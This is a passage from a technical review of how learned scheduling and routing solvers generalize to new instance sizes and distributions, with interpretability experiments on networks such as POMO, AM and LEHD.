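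This difference appears only on instances larger than the training size. On new 6 × 6 instances, d-mSAC trained on noisy data has a gap of 14.3% and mQRDQN has a gap of 14.5%. On the larger instances, d-mSAC trained on the two smallest sizes probably does worse than the "most operations remaining" rule. Zhang, Song and colleagues measured a gap of 14.7% for that rule on 100 × 20 instances from the same kind of generator.

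The training method and the data both matter, since d-mSAC does far better after training on the solver's own schedules. The number of machines might explain d-mSAC's recovery between 6 × 6 and 20 × 20, because the 20 × 20 instances have as many machines as the test instances. Training shape cannot explain it, because both sizes are square. The d-mSAC results also vary between runs, with a reported spread of 7.2 points for the 18.6% average.

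### Flexible job shops

In a flexible job shop, several machines can perform the same operation at different speeds, so the solver has to choose a machine as well as an operation. *DredRL* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained solvers on instances with up to 20 jobs and tested them on instances with up to 200. It compared its own solver with two earlier ones, DANIEL and HGNN.

With processing times from 1 to 99 and greedy decoding, DANIEL's gap is 56.8% on 15 × 10 and 31.5% on 20 × 10. On sizes it had not trained on, the gap is 14.8% (30 × 10) and −1.5% (40 × 10). The gap again shrinks as the number of jobs per machine rises, but the reference schedules make the drop look larger than it is. They come from OR-Tools, a conventional solver, with a 30-minute limit. OR-Tools' makespan per job is 23.1 with 30 jobs, 25.0 with 40 and 21.1 with 100, so its schedules for 40 jobs were probably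 poor.

HGNN behaves quite differently, with gaps of 70% to 139% on these instances, compared with 9% to 16% on instances whose processing times run only from 1 to 20. The gaps are already large at sizes within the training range, so extra jobs cannot be the main cause. HGNN seems to have trouble with the wider spread of processing times.

Good results on larger synthetic instances do not always carry over to other benchmarks. The solver in *RESCHED* (2026), trained on 10 × 5 and 20 × 10 instances, clearly beat DANIEL on larger ones when both had a large training budget, but the learned solvers performed about equally well on public benchmarks.

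### When the shop itself changes

Processing times provide another test of distribution shift, since they vary more widely in Demirkol's benchmark than in Taillard's. On 30 × 20 instances, van Remmerden and colleagues found that the 2020 dispatcher's gap was 33.6% on Taillard's benchmark and 36.7% on Demirkol's. The gap of d-mSAC trained on noisy data rose from 32.8% to 41.2%. The gap of the "most operations remaining" rule, which isn't learned, also rose, from 54.6% to 64.2%, so the Demirkol instances are probably just harder for greedy methods.

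In *PORL*, Toro Diz, Hoss and Klarmann (2026) tested a shift closer to what a factory would face. Their instances represent a particular shop, in which each machine has its own typical processing times and half of the jobs follow fully or partly fixed routes. They took two policies trained on ordinary random 15 × 15 and 20 × 20 instances and ran them on 10 × 10 instances from this shop.

| Method | Gap on the new shop (%) |
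|---|---|
| Policy trained on random 20 × 20 instances | 16.2 |
| Policy trained on random 15 × 15 instances | 14.5 |
| Hand-written rule (FDD/MWR) | 13.6 |
| Policy trained only on the shop's records | 12.5 |
| 15 × 15 policy, retrained on the shop's records | 11.5 |

The hand-written rule, which favours jobs with a lot of work left relative to the work already done, beats both policies. Zhang, Song and colleagues had found the opposite on ordinary random 10 × 10 instances, where this rule had a gap of 36.6% and their dispatcher had a gap of 22.3%. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, all the gaps are smaller in the new shop even though the learned policies have lost their advantage over the rule, which shows why a gap should be compared with a baseline.

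Retraining restored the advantage when the records were good. The records in the table came from applying hand-written rules, with some random choices, to 50 instances. When Toro Diz and colleagues used records of purely random schedules, the retrained policy's gap was 21.1%, worse than with no retraining. Their method also penalizes the policy for moving too far from its original choices, and gaps reached 25% in preliminary runs without that penalty.

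This single scenario changes processing times, job routes and size together, so it cannot show which change made the policies lose their lead.

### Changing workloads and failing machines

The problem is continuous in computer clusters, because jobs keep arriving and the mix of jobs changes. Decima, a learned scheduler for such clusters, uses a graph neural network and information such as expected task durations and the number of tasks left. The survey *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) covers Decima and two similar systems, DeepRM and RLScheduler. Decima and RLScheduler include techniques to keep differences between job arrival sequences from disrupting learning.

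The original experiments, in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), tested Decima on a workload whose average time between job arrivals it had not seen in training. After training on a mixture of other workloads, Decima beat the best hand-written heuristic by 10%. When it also received the time between arrivals as an input, the margin rose to 16%. The reported spread around each of Decima's averages is roughly 40% of the average, so the benefit of the extra input is uncertain. Still, the result shows that a learned scheduler can keep its lead when the arrival rate changes if its training was varied enough.

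Scheduling failures can also compound because unfinished jobs pile up, whereas a routing solver that makes a poor choice still finishes its tour. With some of its components removed, the Decima scheduler could not keep up with arriving jobs, in one case at a load of only 55%.

Controllers that decide how many copies of an online service to run face similar changes in demand. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) trained such controllers on randomly drifting traffic and tested them on five other traffic patterns without retraining. A controller trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, never violated its service target on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic, but it averaged 13.7 violations on bursty traffic and 19.1 on sudden spikes.

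A controller trained with a different algorithm, SAC, had only 8.1 violations on bursty traffic, but it ran an average of 3.2 to 3.8 copies of the service, compared with 2.7 to 3.2 for PPO. Its robustness may therefore come partly from spare capacity. A well-tuned rule based only on current processor use beat many of the learned controllers under these shifts. However, spikes may be hard for any controller, so measuring the loss fairly would require a PPO controller trained on spikes.

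There is less evidence on machine failures. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) trained a dispatcher in a simulated shop where machines break down at random. They tested the dispatcher and 12 hand-written rules on the same 100 sequences of random events. On instances of Taillard's sizes, the dispatcher's makespan was 1.1% shorter than the rules' average. The advantage shrank from 2.2% on 15 × 15 instances to 0.4% on 100 × 20 instances, where several individual rules did slightly better than the dispatcher. On three small instances with random job arrivals as well as breakdowns, the average advantage was about 2%.

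Lassoued and colleagues did not change the failure or arrival patterns after training, so their results cannot show what would happen if machines began to fail more often. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which presents an offline scheduler, offers no guarantee beyond the sizes and distributions it tested. It advises users to watch for changes in the job mix, processing times and machine availability, and to keep a fallback policy ready.

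## Why does a solver trained on one kind of problem fail on another?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for this failure. In larger instances, neighbouring cities are closer together, and the network's attention spreads over more cities. Many solvers also encode the map only once, before they start building the tour, and most train on a narrow range of instances. Experiments partly support each explanation, but no single correction fully removes the drop in performance. Ba and colleagues still list generalization within one type of routing problem as one of the field's two major challenges.

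### Changed distances

If n cities lie at random in a unit square, the chance that a given city has no other city within a distance r is about e^(−nπr²), ignoring the edges of the square. Integrating this over r gives the average distance to the nearest neighbour:

∫ e^(−nπr²) dr = 1/(2√n), with r running from 0 to infinity

When cities are placed uniformly at random in a unit square, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbor is about 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.016 for 1,000. The legs of a good tour shrink at the same rate, so a network trained on 100 cities and then given 1,000 has to choose among legs about a third as long as the ones it trained on.

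As more customers are placed on the same map, each one's nearest neighbour gets closer, but the average distance between customers stays the same. *From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026) measured both distances on CVRP instances with 20, 50 and 100 customers. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 0.124 to 0.075 and then 0.052, while the average distance between any two customers stayed at 0.52. These measurements confirm that the network's inputs change, but showing that this change lengthens the routes requires correcting the distances and testing again.

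Multiplying the coordinates of a 1,000-city instance by √10, or about 3.2, restores the spacing of 0.05 without changing which tour is shortest, but it puts nine tenths of the cities outside the unit square, which contained every city in training. A network can avoid this problem by using only relative quantities, such as the ratio of one leg's length to the next. Even then, *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (Irazusta Garmendia, 2026) points out, the number of inputs and the share of cities near the boundary depend on the instance's size. About 19% of cities lie within one typical spacing of the edge when there are 100 cities, but only 6% when there are 1,000.

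*RsGCN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict which cities are next to each other on the best tour, and a search procedure uses these predictions to build and improve a tour. For each city, the network uses a patch of at most 50 cities, rescaled separately to fill a unit square. The network was trained on instances of up to 100 cities. On 1,000 cities, the search had a gap of 0.43% with the network's predictions and 0.67% when it used each city's five nearest neighbours instead.

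Removing the stretching made the guidance worse. Removing the 50-city limit as well made it useless at 1,000 cities and above, where the search improved its tours more slowly than it did using the five nearest neighbours. The guidance therefore depends on both the distances and the number of cities that feed into each city's encoding.

### Diluted attention

Attention layers also use the softmax formula to turn scores into weights. Suppose one city scores c higher than each of the other n − 1 cities, which all have the same score s. Its weight is

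e^(s+c) / (e^(s+c) + (n − 1)·e^s) = e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

With c = 5, e^c is about 148. The preferred city's weight is then 148/(148 + 99) = 0.60 for 100 cities but only 148/(148 + 999) = 0.13 for 1,000, even though its lead is the same in both cases.

Dilution is weaker if the additional cities score very low, because they add little to the softmax denominator. Dilution in the final softmax also cannot change a greedy choice, because a greedy solver picks the highest-scoring city however small its probability is. Dilution can only harm greedy choices earlier, by mixing too much irrelevant information into the vectors that determine the scores.

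*Distance-aware Attention Reshaping* (2024) calls this problem "attention dispersion" and suggests two causes. A larger instance has more nearby cities that resemble good choices, and the network may also give high scores to unrelated cities by chance. As a remedy, the paper uses distances to reshape the attention scores.

*Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler correction: multiply every attention score by ln(n)/ln(m), where n is the number of cities in the test instance and m is the number in training. For a network trained on 100 cities and tested on 1,000, the factor is 1.5. In the example above, the lead of 5 becomes 7.5 and the weight becomes 0.64, close to the original 0.60.

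Multiplying the lead by 1.5 keeps the weight constant only if the lead is about 4.6, because going from 100 to 1,000 cities requires adding about 2.3 to the lead. A city with a lead of 2 has a weight of 0.07 among 100 cities but only 0.02 among 1,000, even after the correction.

The factor requires no retraining, so researchers can test it on an otherwise unchanged network. On the TSP, Xiao and colleagues found that it reduced LEHD's gap at 1,000 cities from 3.2% to 2.6%, and POMO's gap at 200 cities from 2.1% to 1.7%. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports larger relative improvements at 1,000 cities of 46%, 45% and 33% for networks with 1.3 million, 9 million and 21 million parameters.

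The correction can also make a solver perform worse. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a POMO network trained on CVRP instances with 50 customers, the gap at 200 customers rose from 11.3% to 15.4%. They suggest that the correction made the network return to the depot too often.

Dilution also doesn't fully explain how uncertain networks become on unfamiliar sizes. Lassoued and colleagues measured the entropy of AM's choices, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many candidates. On 100 customers, a network trained on 20 was about twice as uncertain as one trained on 100, as dilution would predict. On 20 customers, the formula predicts that the network trained on 100 would be too decisive, because the best choice has fewer competitors, but it was more uncertain than the network trained on 20. High entropy may therefore be a general sign of unfamiliar instances, and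 does not by itself show that attention is diluted.

### One encoding for the whole tour

Halfway through a TSP tour, the remaining problem depends only on the current city, the first city and the unvisited ones. In AM and POMO, the fixed vectors for these cities still contain information about all the others, including those already visited.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems*, argue that encoding the problem only once makes the encoder's task too hard. The encoding has to contain the information needed for every remaining problem that could arise, and the number of possible sets of unvisited cities doubles with each additional city. A small decoder must then extract what matters at the current step. LEHD avoids this by re-encoding at every step.

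Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether irrelevant information harms performance by adding 100 random customers to CVRP instances with 100 customers. POMO's encoder processed all 200, but its decoder received only the vectors of the original 100. POMO's gap rose only from 1.0% to 1.9%. In a similar test with extra customers at every step, LEHD's gap rose from 3.6% to 13.0% and BQ's from 2.7% to 16.0%.

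Irrelevant customers worsen POMO's solutions much less than large instances do, which weakens the simplest version of the argument. LEHD's sensitivity to irrelevant customers is not a problem in normal use, because it removes visited customers from its input.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues then looked for the bottleneck by retraining or enlarging parts of POMO. All the networks in the table were first trained on problems with 100 customers. The gaps are percentages relative to LKH-3.

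| Version of POMO | 100 customers | 500 customers | 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 11.1 | 110.6 |
| Decoder retrained on large instances | 2.6 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Encoder retrained on large instances | 3.1 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Both retrained on large instances | 2.6 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| No normalization | 0.9 | 13.0 | 33.3 |
| No normalization, larger encoder | 0.9 | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| No normalization, larger decoder | 0.7 | 8.2 | 18.1 |

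Enlarging the decoder helps more than adding two layers to the encoder, which suggests that the small decoder is part of the problem. At 500 and 1,000 customers, retraining only the decoder works less well than retraining only the encoder. Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that the decoder's design may be at fault, but faulty encodings would produce the same pattern, since retraining the decoder leaves them unchanged.

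Encoding each map only once cannot be the whole reason for POMO's failure, because the version with a retrained encoder also does this and has a gap of 9.6% at 1,000 customers instead of 110.6%. Normalization also matters. Removing it cuts the gap at 1,000 customers by more than two thirds but slightly increases the gap at 500.

The improved solver, ReLD, keeps the fixed encoding but changes the decoder. It adds the current customer's vector and the remaining capacity directly to the query, passes the query through another small layer and lowers the scores of distant customers. ReLD is also trained on problems with 40 to 100 customers and varied vehicle capacities. At 1,000 customers, its gap is 6.8%, compared with 4.9% for LEHD. Most of the difference between the two designs disappears, but ReLD's broader training may account for some of the improvement.

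### Narrow training data

A network can do well on its training instances by relying on spurious features, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in those instances but have no necessary connection to it. These patterns may not hold when the instances change.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such weaknesses by changing instances in ways that left the correct answer known. One test used satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, (a or b or not c) and (a or c) is true whenever a is true. Each bracket is a clause and needs at least one true term. Once a solution is known, adding or removing other terms leaves the formula satisfiable as long as each clause keeps a term that the solution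 makes true.

NeuroSAT is a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Changing 0.2% of the terms, with the changes chosen to mislead the network, was enough to make it miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so a test on randomly altered formulas would have missed the problem.

For the TSP, researchers added cities to an instance whose shortest tour they already knew. Inserting a new city Z between P and Q, which are neighbours on that tour, adds a detour of d(P,Z) + d(Q,Z) − d(P,Q). If every other pair of cities gives a larger detour, the new shortest tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. This is because removing Z from any tour leaves a tour of the original cities, which cannot be shorter than the old shortest tour. Every tour that includes Z is therefore at least as long as the old shortest tour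 plus the smallest detour, and inserting Z between P and Q gives exactly that length.

The network ConvTSP predicts which connections belong to the shortest tour, and adding five cities in this way to 20-city instances raised its gap above 2%. This is a much smaller loss than many solvers show on large instances. A different network, which predicts whether a tour of a given length exists, was wrong in most cases where such a tour existed.

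Geisler and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned spurious features or only an easier version of the problem. They also noted that a network too limited to learn the full problem could fail in the same way. Training NeuroSAT further on altered formulas helped only a little. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, its accuracy under attack rose from 39% to 44%, and its ordinary accuracy from 81% to 83%.

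Later experiments with routing solvers give clearer evidence that training data matter. After Askari and colleagues retrained the POMO network on clustered instances, it built better tours of 500 cities on all seven layouts, and it built them in a different pattern.

Training on clusters exposes the network to short distances as well as more varied layouts, and either could have improved its results on large instances. Near the centre of a cluster, neighbouring cities are only about 0.015 apart, almost the same as in a uniform instance of 1,000 cities.

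Xiao and colleagues warn that what a network learns from one layout can conflict with what it learns from another, and that a network trained on several layouts may do worse on one of them than a network trained on that layout alone. To address this, they share one encoder among several small decoders, one for each training layout.

### Why test scores cannot identify the cause

The causes can reinforce one another. Irazusta Garmendia studied solvers that improve a finished tour by removing two legs and reconnecting the pieces. A tour of 100 cities allows 4,850 such moves, while a tour of 1,000 cities allows nearly 500,000. The best moves also save less distance on larger tours because the legs are shorter. An error in the network's scores that is harmless at 100 cities can therefore keep the solver from choosing the best move at 1,000.

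The solver NICO represents legs by relative lengths and angles, and adds the exact saving from each move to that move's score. After training on problems with at most 100 cities, it has a gap of 1.1% at 1,000 cities, compared with 36% for the best earlier learned solver of this kind. In a controlled comparison, the relative measurements helped only when the network also received the exact savings, because it could not compute them without absolute positions. Someone who tested the relative measurements alone might have wrongly concluded that changed distances did not matter.

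The causes of failure may also differ between larger and smaller instances. Lassoued and colleagues identified another possible cause in the averaged vector that AM's decoder uses to summarize the map. Averaging over more customers makes the summaries of different maps more alike. Their variance is about 0.0014 with 20 customers and 0.0003 to 0.0004 with 100. On instances with 20 customers, a network trained on 100 therefore receives summaries unlike those it was trained on.

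The table shows the effect of changing one part of AM at a time while holding the vehicle's capacity constant. Each figure is the percentage by which a network's routes were longer than those of the same kind of network trained at the test size.

| Change to AM | Trained on 20, tested on 100 | Trained on 100, tested on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Attention scores scaled for size | 3.8 | 7.5 |
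| Learned weights in the average | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Encoder that weights all other customers equally | 2.2 | 13.2 |

Scaling the attention scores mainly helps on larger instances, while the learned weights help on smaller ones. The benefit of the weights depends on the design of the network that computes them. With a simpler network, the loss in going from 100 to 20 customers was 1.3 percentage points worse than with the plain average.

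On larger instances, the equal-weight encoder produces routes 1.2% longer than those of the unmodified AM. It seems to work best there only because its loss is measured against a network with the same encoder, trained on 100 customers, that also produces worse routes.

Vehicle capacity can also make the cause of a failure harder to identify. In the CVRP tests by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, the capacity rises from 50 with 100 customers to 250 with 1,000, so a full vehicle serves about 50 customers instead of about ten. POMO's gap of 110.6% therefore reflects many more stops per route as well as more customers overall. They also found that a version of their solver trained with one capacity struggled with very different capacities, even on relatively small instances.

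A successful correction does not establish the cause of a failure either, because retraining the encoder, removing normalization and training on other layouts each change several things inside a network. To separate the causes, researchers need test instances that change one property at a time. For example, shrinking a 100-city map to about a third of its width produces the spacing of a 1,000-city map without adding cities to the network's attention calculation.

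## What rules do routing solvers follow inside?

AM and POMO appear to build tours in a fixed geometric pattern, moving around the map in one direction while alternating between its edge and its middle. LEHD's choices depend on where the tour could go over the next few steps and on the direction of the city where the tour must end. This account comes mainly from experiments by Askari and colleagues on all three networks.

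The evidence for these rules varies in strength. Researchers can describe a pattern in finished tours, but different computations can produce the same pattern. Probes show what information a network encodes, and interventions test whether its choices depend on that information.

### Onion layers and direction of travel

A rubber band stretched around all the cities on a map touches those on the convex hull, which form the outermost layer. Removing them and stretching a new band around the rest gives the next layer, and repeating this until no cities remain divides the cities into nested "onion layers". Askari and colleagues scale each city's depth so that the outermost layer is 0 and the deepest is 1. They count one oscillation each time a tour leaves the outer region, gets at least about halfway to the deepest layer and returns.

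They also measure the tour's direction of travel. At each step, they record the angle between the tour's first leg and the line from the start city to the current city, then average this angle over many maps. A steadily falling average means the tours tend to turn clockwise around the start.

On the TSP, POMO's average angle moves clockwise and AM's moves anticlockwise, while the other solvers have no consistent direction. AM and POMO also oscillate between outer and inner layers much more than the other solvers do, and the difference grows with the number of cities.

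A closed tour has the same length in either direction, so a solver can use either one. *Enhanced Filtering Algorithms for the Euclidean Traveling Salesperson Problem* (2026) makes a conventional solver consider only clockwise tours. It relies on a 1994 proof that a shortest tour visits the hull cities in their order around the hull. A solver that sweeps clockwise can therefore still produce an optimal tour, and any wasted distance must come from how it handles the cities in between.

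The averaged angle would stay near zero if a solver went clockwise on half the maps and anticlockwise on the other half, so LEHD's lack of a consistent direction doesn't show that its individual tours never sweep around the map. LEHD may have no preferred direction because it learned from stretches of optimal tours taken in either direction. AM and POMO had no example tours to copy, so reinforcement learning could have settled on either direction by chance.

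The pattern is less uniform on the CVRP. POMO still moves clockwise within each route, but AM has a mild clockwise tendency instead of an anticlockwise one. Most routes are too short for many oscillations, so Askari and colleagues split each route at the customer farthest from the depot and counted steps towards the depot before that point and steps away from it afterwards. POMO made more of these reversals than LEHD, L2C-Insert and HGS. AM made about as many as POMO on small instances but far fewer with 1,000 customers.

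Askari and colleagues hypothesize that the sweep comes from the small decoder, the only part of AM and POMO that takes the current step into account. They did not test this by changing the decoder, and they did not intervene on the sweep. The networks may not compute angles or layers. POMO also builds tours in this pattern at 100 cities, where its gap is only 0.85%, so the pattern does not always produce long tours.

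### LEHD's look-ahead

Askari and colleagues examined attention maps from LEHD and found high weights from the current city to the next city on the tour and to several cities after it.

Linear probes were trained on the vectors of the unvisited cities to test whether LEHD's activations contain its later choices. Each probe computes a score w·r + b from a city's vector r and predicts that LEHD will visit the highest-scoring city a given number of steps later. A prediction is correct if LEHD chooses that city at that step, whether or not the choice is optimal. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for LEHD's fifth decoder layer. The middle column covers only steps at which LEHD did not choose the nearest city.

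| Steps ahead | 100 cities | 100 cities, next choice not the nearest | 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.4 |

Askari and colleagues put the limit of LEHD's effective look-ahead at four or five steps. At five steps, the probes are still far more accurate than a random guess among 50 unvisited cities, which would be right 2% of the time. But a city visited five steps later is usually close to the current one, so a probe that used only distance would also beat a random guess. The test on steps where LEHD does not choose the nearest city reduces this problem but does not remove it, so the results for two and three steps are more convincing.

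For AM and POMO, the probes are nearly perfect at one step but much less accurate beyond that, especially on larger instances. The comparison with LEHD isn't exact, because LEHD recomputes its city vectors at every step and these networks don't, so their probes use products of the decoder's output and the fixed vectors.

Earlier probing by Zhang, Cao and colleagues had identified two dimensions of LEHD's vectors as especially important to its choices, but it did not test whether the network used information about later steps. Askari and colleagues tested this with an intervention:

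1. At a given step, they identified LEHD's preferred next city, A, and its second choice, B.
2. They forced LEHD to choose B, let it continue greedily and recorded the next four cities after B.
3. They returned to the original step and changed the vectors of those four cities, leaving the vectors of A and B alone.
4. They measured how much B's score rose relative to A's.

The change they made to each vector was

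r′ = r + α·w/‖w‖²

where w is the probe's direction for the relevant number of steps ahead. Because w·w = ‖w‖², this raises the probe's score by exactly α. With α = 5, LEHD's scores shifted towards B. Random changes of the same size had little effect, as did changes to cities much later on the route. The same intervention worked on the CVRP. The reported measure is the average difference in scores, so it does not show how often LEHD actually switched from A to B.

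The change was about a quarter of the original vector's length and left its direction similar (cosine similarity 0.97). Because the change was this small and random changes had only a weak effect, abnormal activations alone are unlikely to have caused the shift.

In another experiment, Askari and colleagues moved the cities themselves. They used only steps at which B had a probability above 20%, because most steps have just one plausible choice. Moving the cities after B closer together along the route shifted LEHD's scores towards B, and the effect grew later in the tour. POMO's scores shifted much less.

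Moving these cities farther apart had no meaningful effect. If LEHD were adding up the lengths of the two possible routes, B's score should have fallen. LEHD might instead respond to a simpler cue, such as how closely other cities follow one another beyond B. Askari and colleagues compare its behaviour to model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps, takes the first one and then plans again. The experiments suggest that LEHD's choice depends on later cities, but not that it explicitly compares whole plans.

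### Where the tour has to end

At any point in a TSP tour, the remaining route must run from the current city through the unvisited cities to the start city. If the current city is at 0 on a line, the unvisited cities are at −1 and 1, and the start is at −3, the best order is 1 and then −1, which gives a route of length 5. The opposite order gives 7. If the start were at 3 instead, the best order would reverse to −1 and then 1.

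To test whether the networks respond this way, Askari and colleagues replaced the start city's vector with that of a visited city and compared the order of the remaining cities before and after the change. Their similarity score is the length of the longest sequence of cities that appears in the same order in both routes, not necessarily consecutively, divided by the number of cities. They also compared the new route with the reverse of the original.

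The angle in the table is the one between the true start and its replacement, as seen from the current city.

| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 60–90° | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 120–150° | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 150–180° | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

When the replacement lies roughly opposite the true start, LEHD's new route resembles the original more closely backwards than forwards. POMO's route barely changes.

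The start city's direction affects LEHD's next choice more than its distance does. Replacing the start city with one within 15° of the same direction, but at least 30% nearer or farther away, had the smallest effect on that choice. The current city influences the next choice more than the start city does. Replacing the current city's vector with an average one reduced the probability of LEHD's original choice much more than replacing the start city's vector did.

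AM falls between the two. Early in the tour, the similarity of its routes to the originals drops from 0.63 to 0.38 as the angle widens, but their similarity to the reversed originals never exceeds 0.27. AM and POMO both sweep around the map, yet AM's route depends much more on the start city's vector. This may be because AM chooses its own start city. When the researchers chose the start instead, patching affected AM's next choice less.

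On the CVRP, every route starts at the depot, and patching the depot does not produce the same reversal. With 500 customers, the similarity of LEHD's routes to the originals falls from 0.50 to 0.12 as the angle widens, while their similarity to the reversed originals stays between 0.11 and 0.13. POMO's routes change drastically at every angle, with similarities of at most 0.17. Askari and colleagues explain that changing the depot's vector often sends vehicles to different groups of customers. POMO's insensitivity to the start city therefore applies only to the TSP.

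LEHD's vectors for the current city also become similar across maps. Their average cosine similarity is 0.89 in the fourth decoder layer, compared with 0.38 for random unvisited cities. Askari and colleagues suggest that LEHD evaluates each map relative to the current city. The similarity could also arise if the vectors mainly mark which city is the current one, and we cannot tell from this measurement which explanation is right.

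### Retraining on clustered cities

Askari and colleagues' experiment of retraining POMO and LEHD on clustered maps comes closest to linking a rule to a failure. They changed only the training instances and kept each network's architecture and training method. The table gives the optimality gaps in per cent.

| Test instances | POMO | POMO, retrained | LEHD | LEHD, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
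| 20 uniform | 5.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 uniform | 0.85 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 200 uniform | 4.2 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 500 uniform | 34.0 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 uniform | 51.8 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 clustered | 7.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 clustered | 66.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 |

Retraining reduces both solvers' gaps on the largest instances, even when the cities are uniformly distributed. It also cuts the crossings in POMO's tours of 1,000 uniform cities from 156 to 38. But it makes POMO worse on 100 and 200 uniform cities, which are near the original training size.

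The retrained POMO also builds tours differently. It swings between the outer and inner layers of individual clusters more than the original does, but still moves around the map in its usual direction. Askari and colleagues conclude that it applies its old strategy within each cluster before moving to the next. They suggest that clustered training may similarly encourage LEHD to divide a map into smaller problems, but they call this a behavioural hypothesis, not direct evidence of a mechanism.

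These results show that training data affect both the pattern and the gap. The pattern may not cause the gap, however, because retraining may also have changed how the networks handle short distances. Even after retraining, POMO does worse than the nearest-neighbour rule at 1,000 cities.

Askari and colleagues attribute the rigid pattern to training on uniform maps, but a network trained on clustered maps also sweeps. Uniform training may explain where POMO makes its inward and outward trips, but it cannot be the only reason POMO goes round in one direction.

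### Features inside an encoder

The probes and patching experiments test facts that researchers chose in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can suggest features they had not thought to look for. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, applied one to a solver with an AM-like architecture. They trained the solver by reinforcement learning on 100 uniformly distributed cities and reported tours within about 1% of optimal.

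The autoencoder takes the vector x that the solver's encoder produces for a city and computes z = Wx + b, where z has four times as many entries as x. It keeps the largest 10% of these entries, sets the rest to zero and reconstructs x from what remains. After training on the encoder's output for 100,000 maps, its reconstructions were near-perfect.

To interpret a feature, Narad and colleagues overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by how strongly it activated the feature. Some features were most active for cities on the convex hull. Others responded to dense groups of cities or separated one part of the map from another. They identified these patterns by eye, and they had chosen the autoencoder's settings partly because the resulting features looked interpretable.

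Some of the features may have a simpler explanation. On a uniform map, hull cities lie near the edges of the square, so a feature that responds to extreme coordinates would look like a hull detector. A feature that separates left from right might depend only on a city's horizontal coordinate. Maps whose hull lies well inside the square could help distinguish a hull feature from an edge feature.

Narad and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational and leave causal tests for future work, so the solver might not use the hull feature when it chooses a city.

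*Beyond Solving*, a later study by the same researchers (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026), used the activations of a road-routing solver to predict which stop would save the most travel if a planner dropped it. On routes with 100 stops, the best stop was among the top five predictions in 69.8% of cases, compared with 30.9% for predictions from the raw route data. With 500 stops, the raw data worked better, at 34.1% compared with 25.0% for the activations. The solver's activations can therefore help answer a question that isn't directly part of its task, since it has to visit every stop and never decides which to drop.

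### Rewriting a solver as readable programs

Another approach is to build a readable copy of a solver. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, did this for POMO and LEHD. Each copy contains a set of short Python programs, and each program scores the possible next cities by its own rule. A neural network called a router then decides how much weight to give each program at each step:

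p(city) = Σ weightₘ · pₘ(city)

where pₘ is the probability distribution that program m assigns to the cities. A language model writes the programs and revises them where they disagree with the original solver. The method also adds programs for choices that none of the existing ones reproduce, and removes redundant ones. The final TSP copies have 14 programs for POMO and 11 for LEHD.

One of POMO's programs favours isolated cities, which could require a long detour if the tour left them until later. Its score for a city is

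−(distance from the current city) + (1.5 + 2t) · (distance to the nearest other unvisited city)

where t measures progress through the tour. Suppose city A is 0.05 away and has an unvisited neighbour at a distance of 0.02, while city B is 0.10 away and its nearest unvisited neighbour is 0.05 from it. At the start, when t = 0, A scores −0.020 and B scores −0.025, so the program prefers A. Halfway through, when t = 0.5, A scores 0 and B scores 0.025, so the program prefers B.

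Other programs in POMO's copy favour cities near the edge of the map early in the tour and later give more weight to the trip back to the start. LEHD's copy combines a preference for short legs with estimates of the distance back to the start.

The table shows how closely the copies match solvers trained and tested on 100 cities or customers. Agreement is the percentage of steps along the original's greedy tours at which the copy and the original rank the same next city first. The other columns show how much longer the copy's solutions are than the original's, in percent.

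| Original solver | Agreement (%) | Extra length, greedy (%) | Extra length, with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, TSP | 94.1 | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| LEHD, TSP | 94.7 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| POMO, CVRP | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| LEHD, CVRP | 85.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

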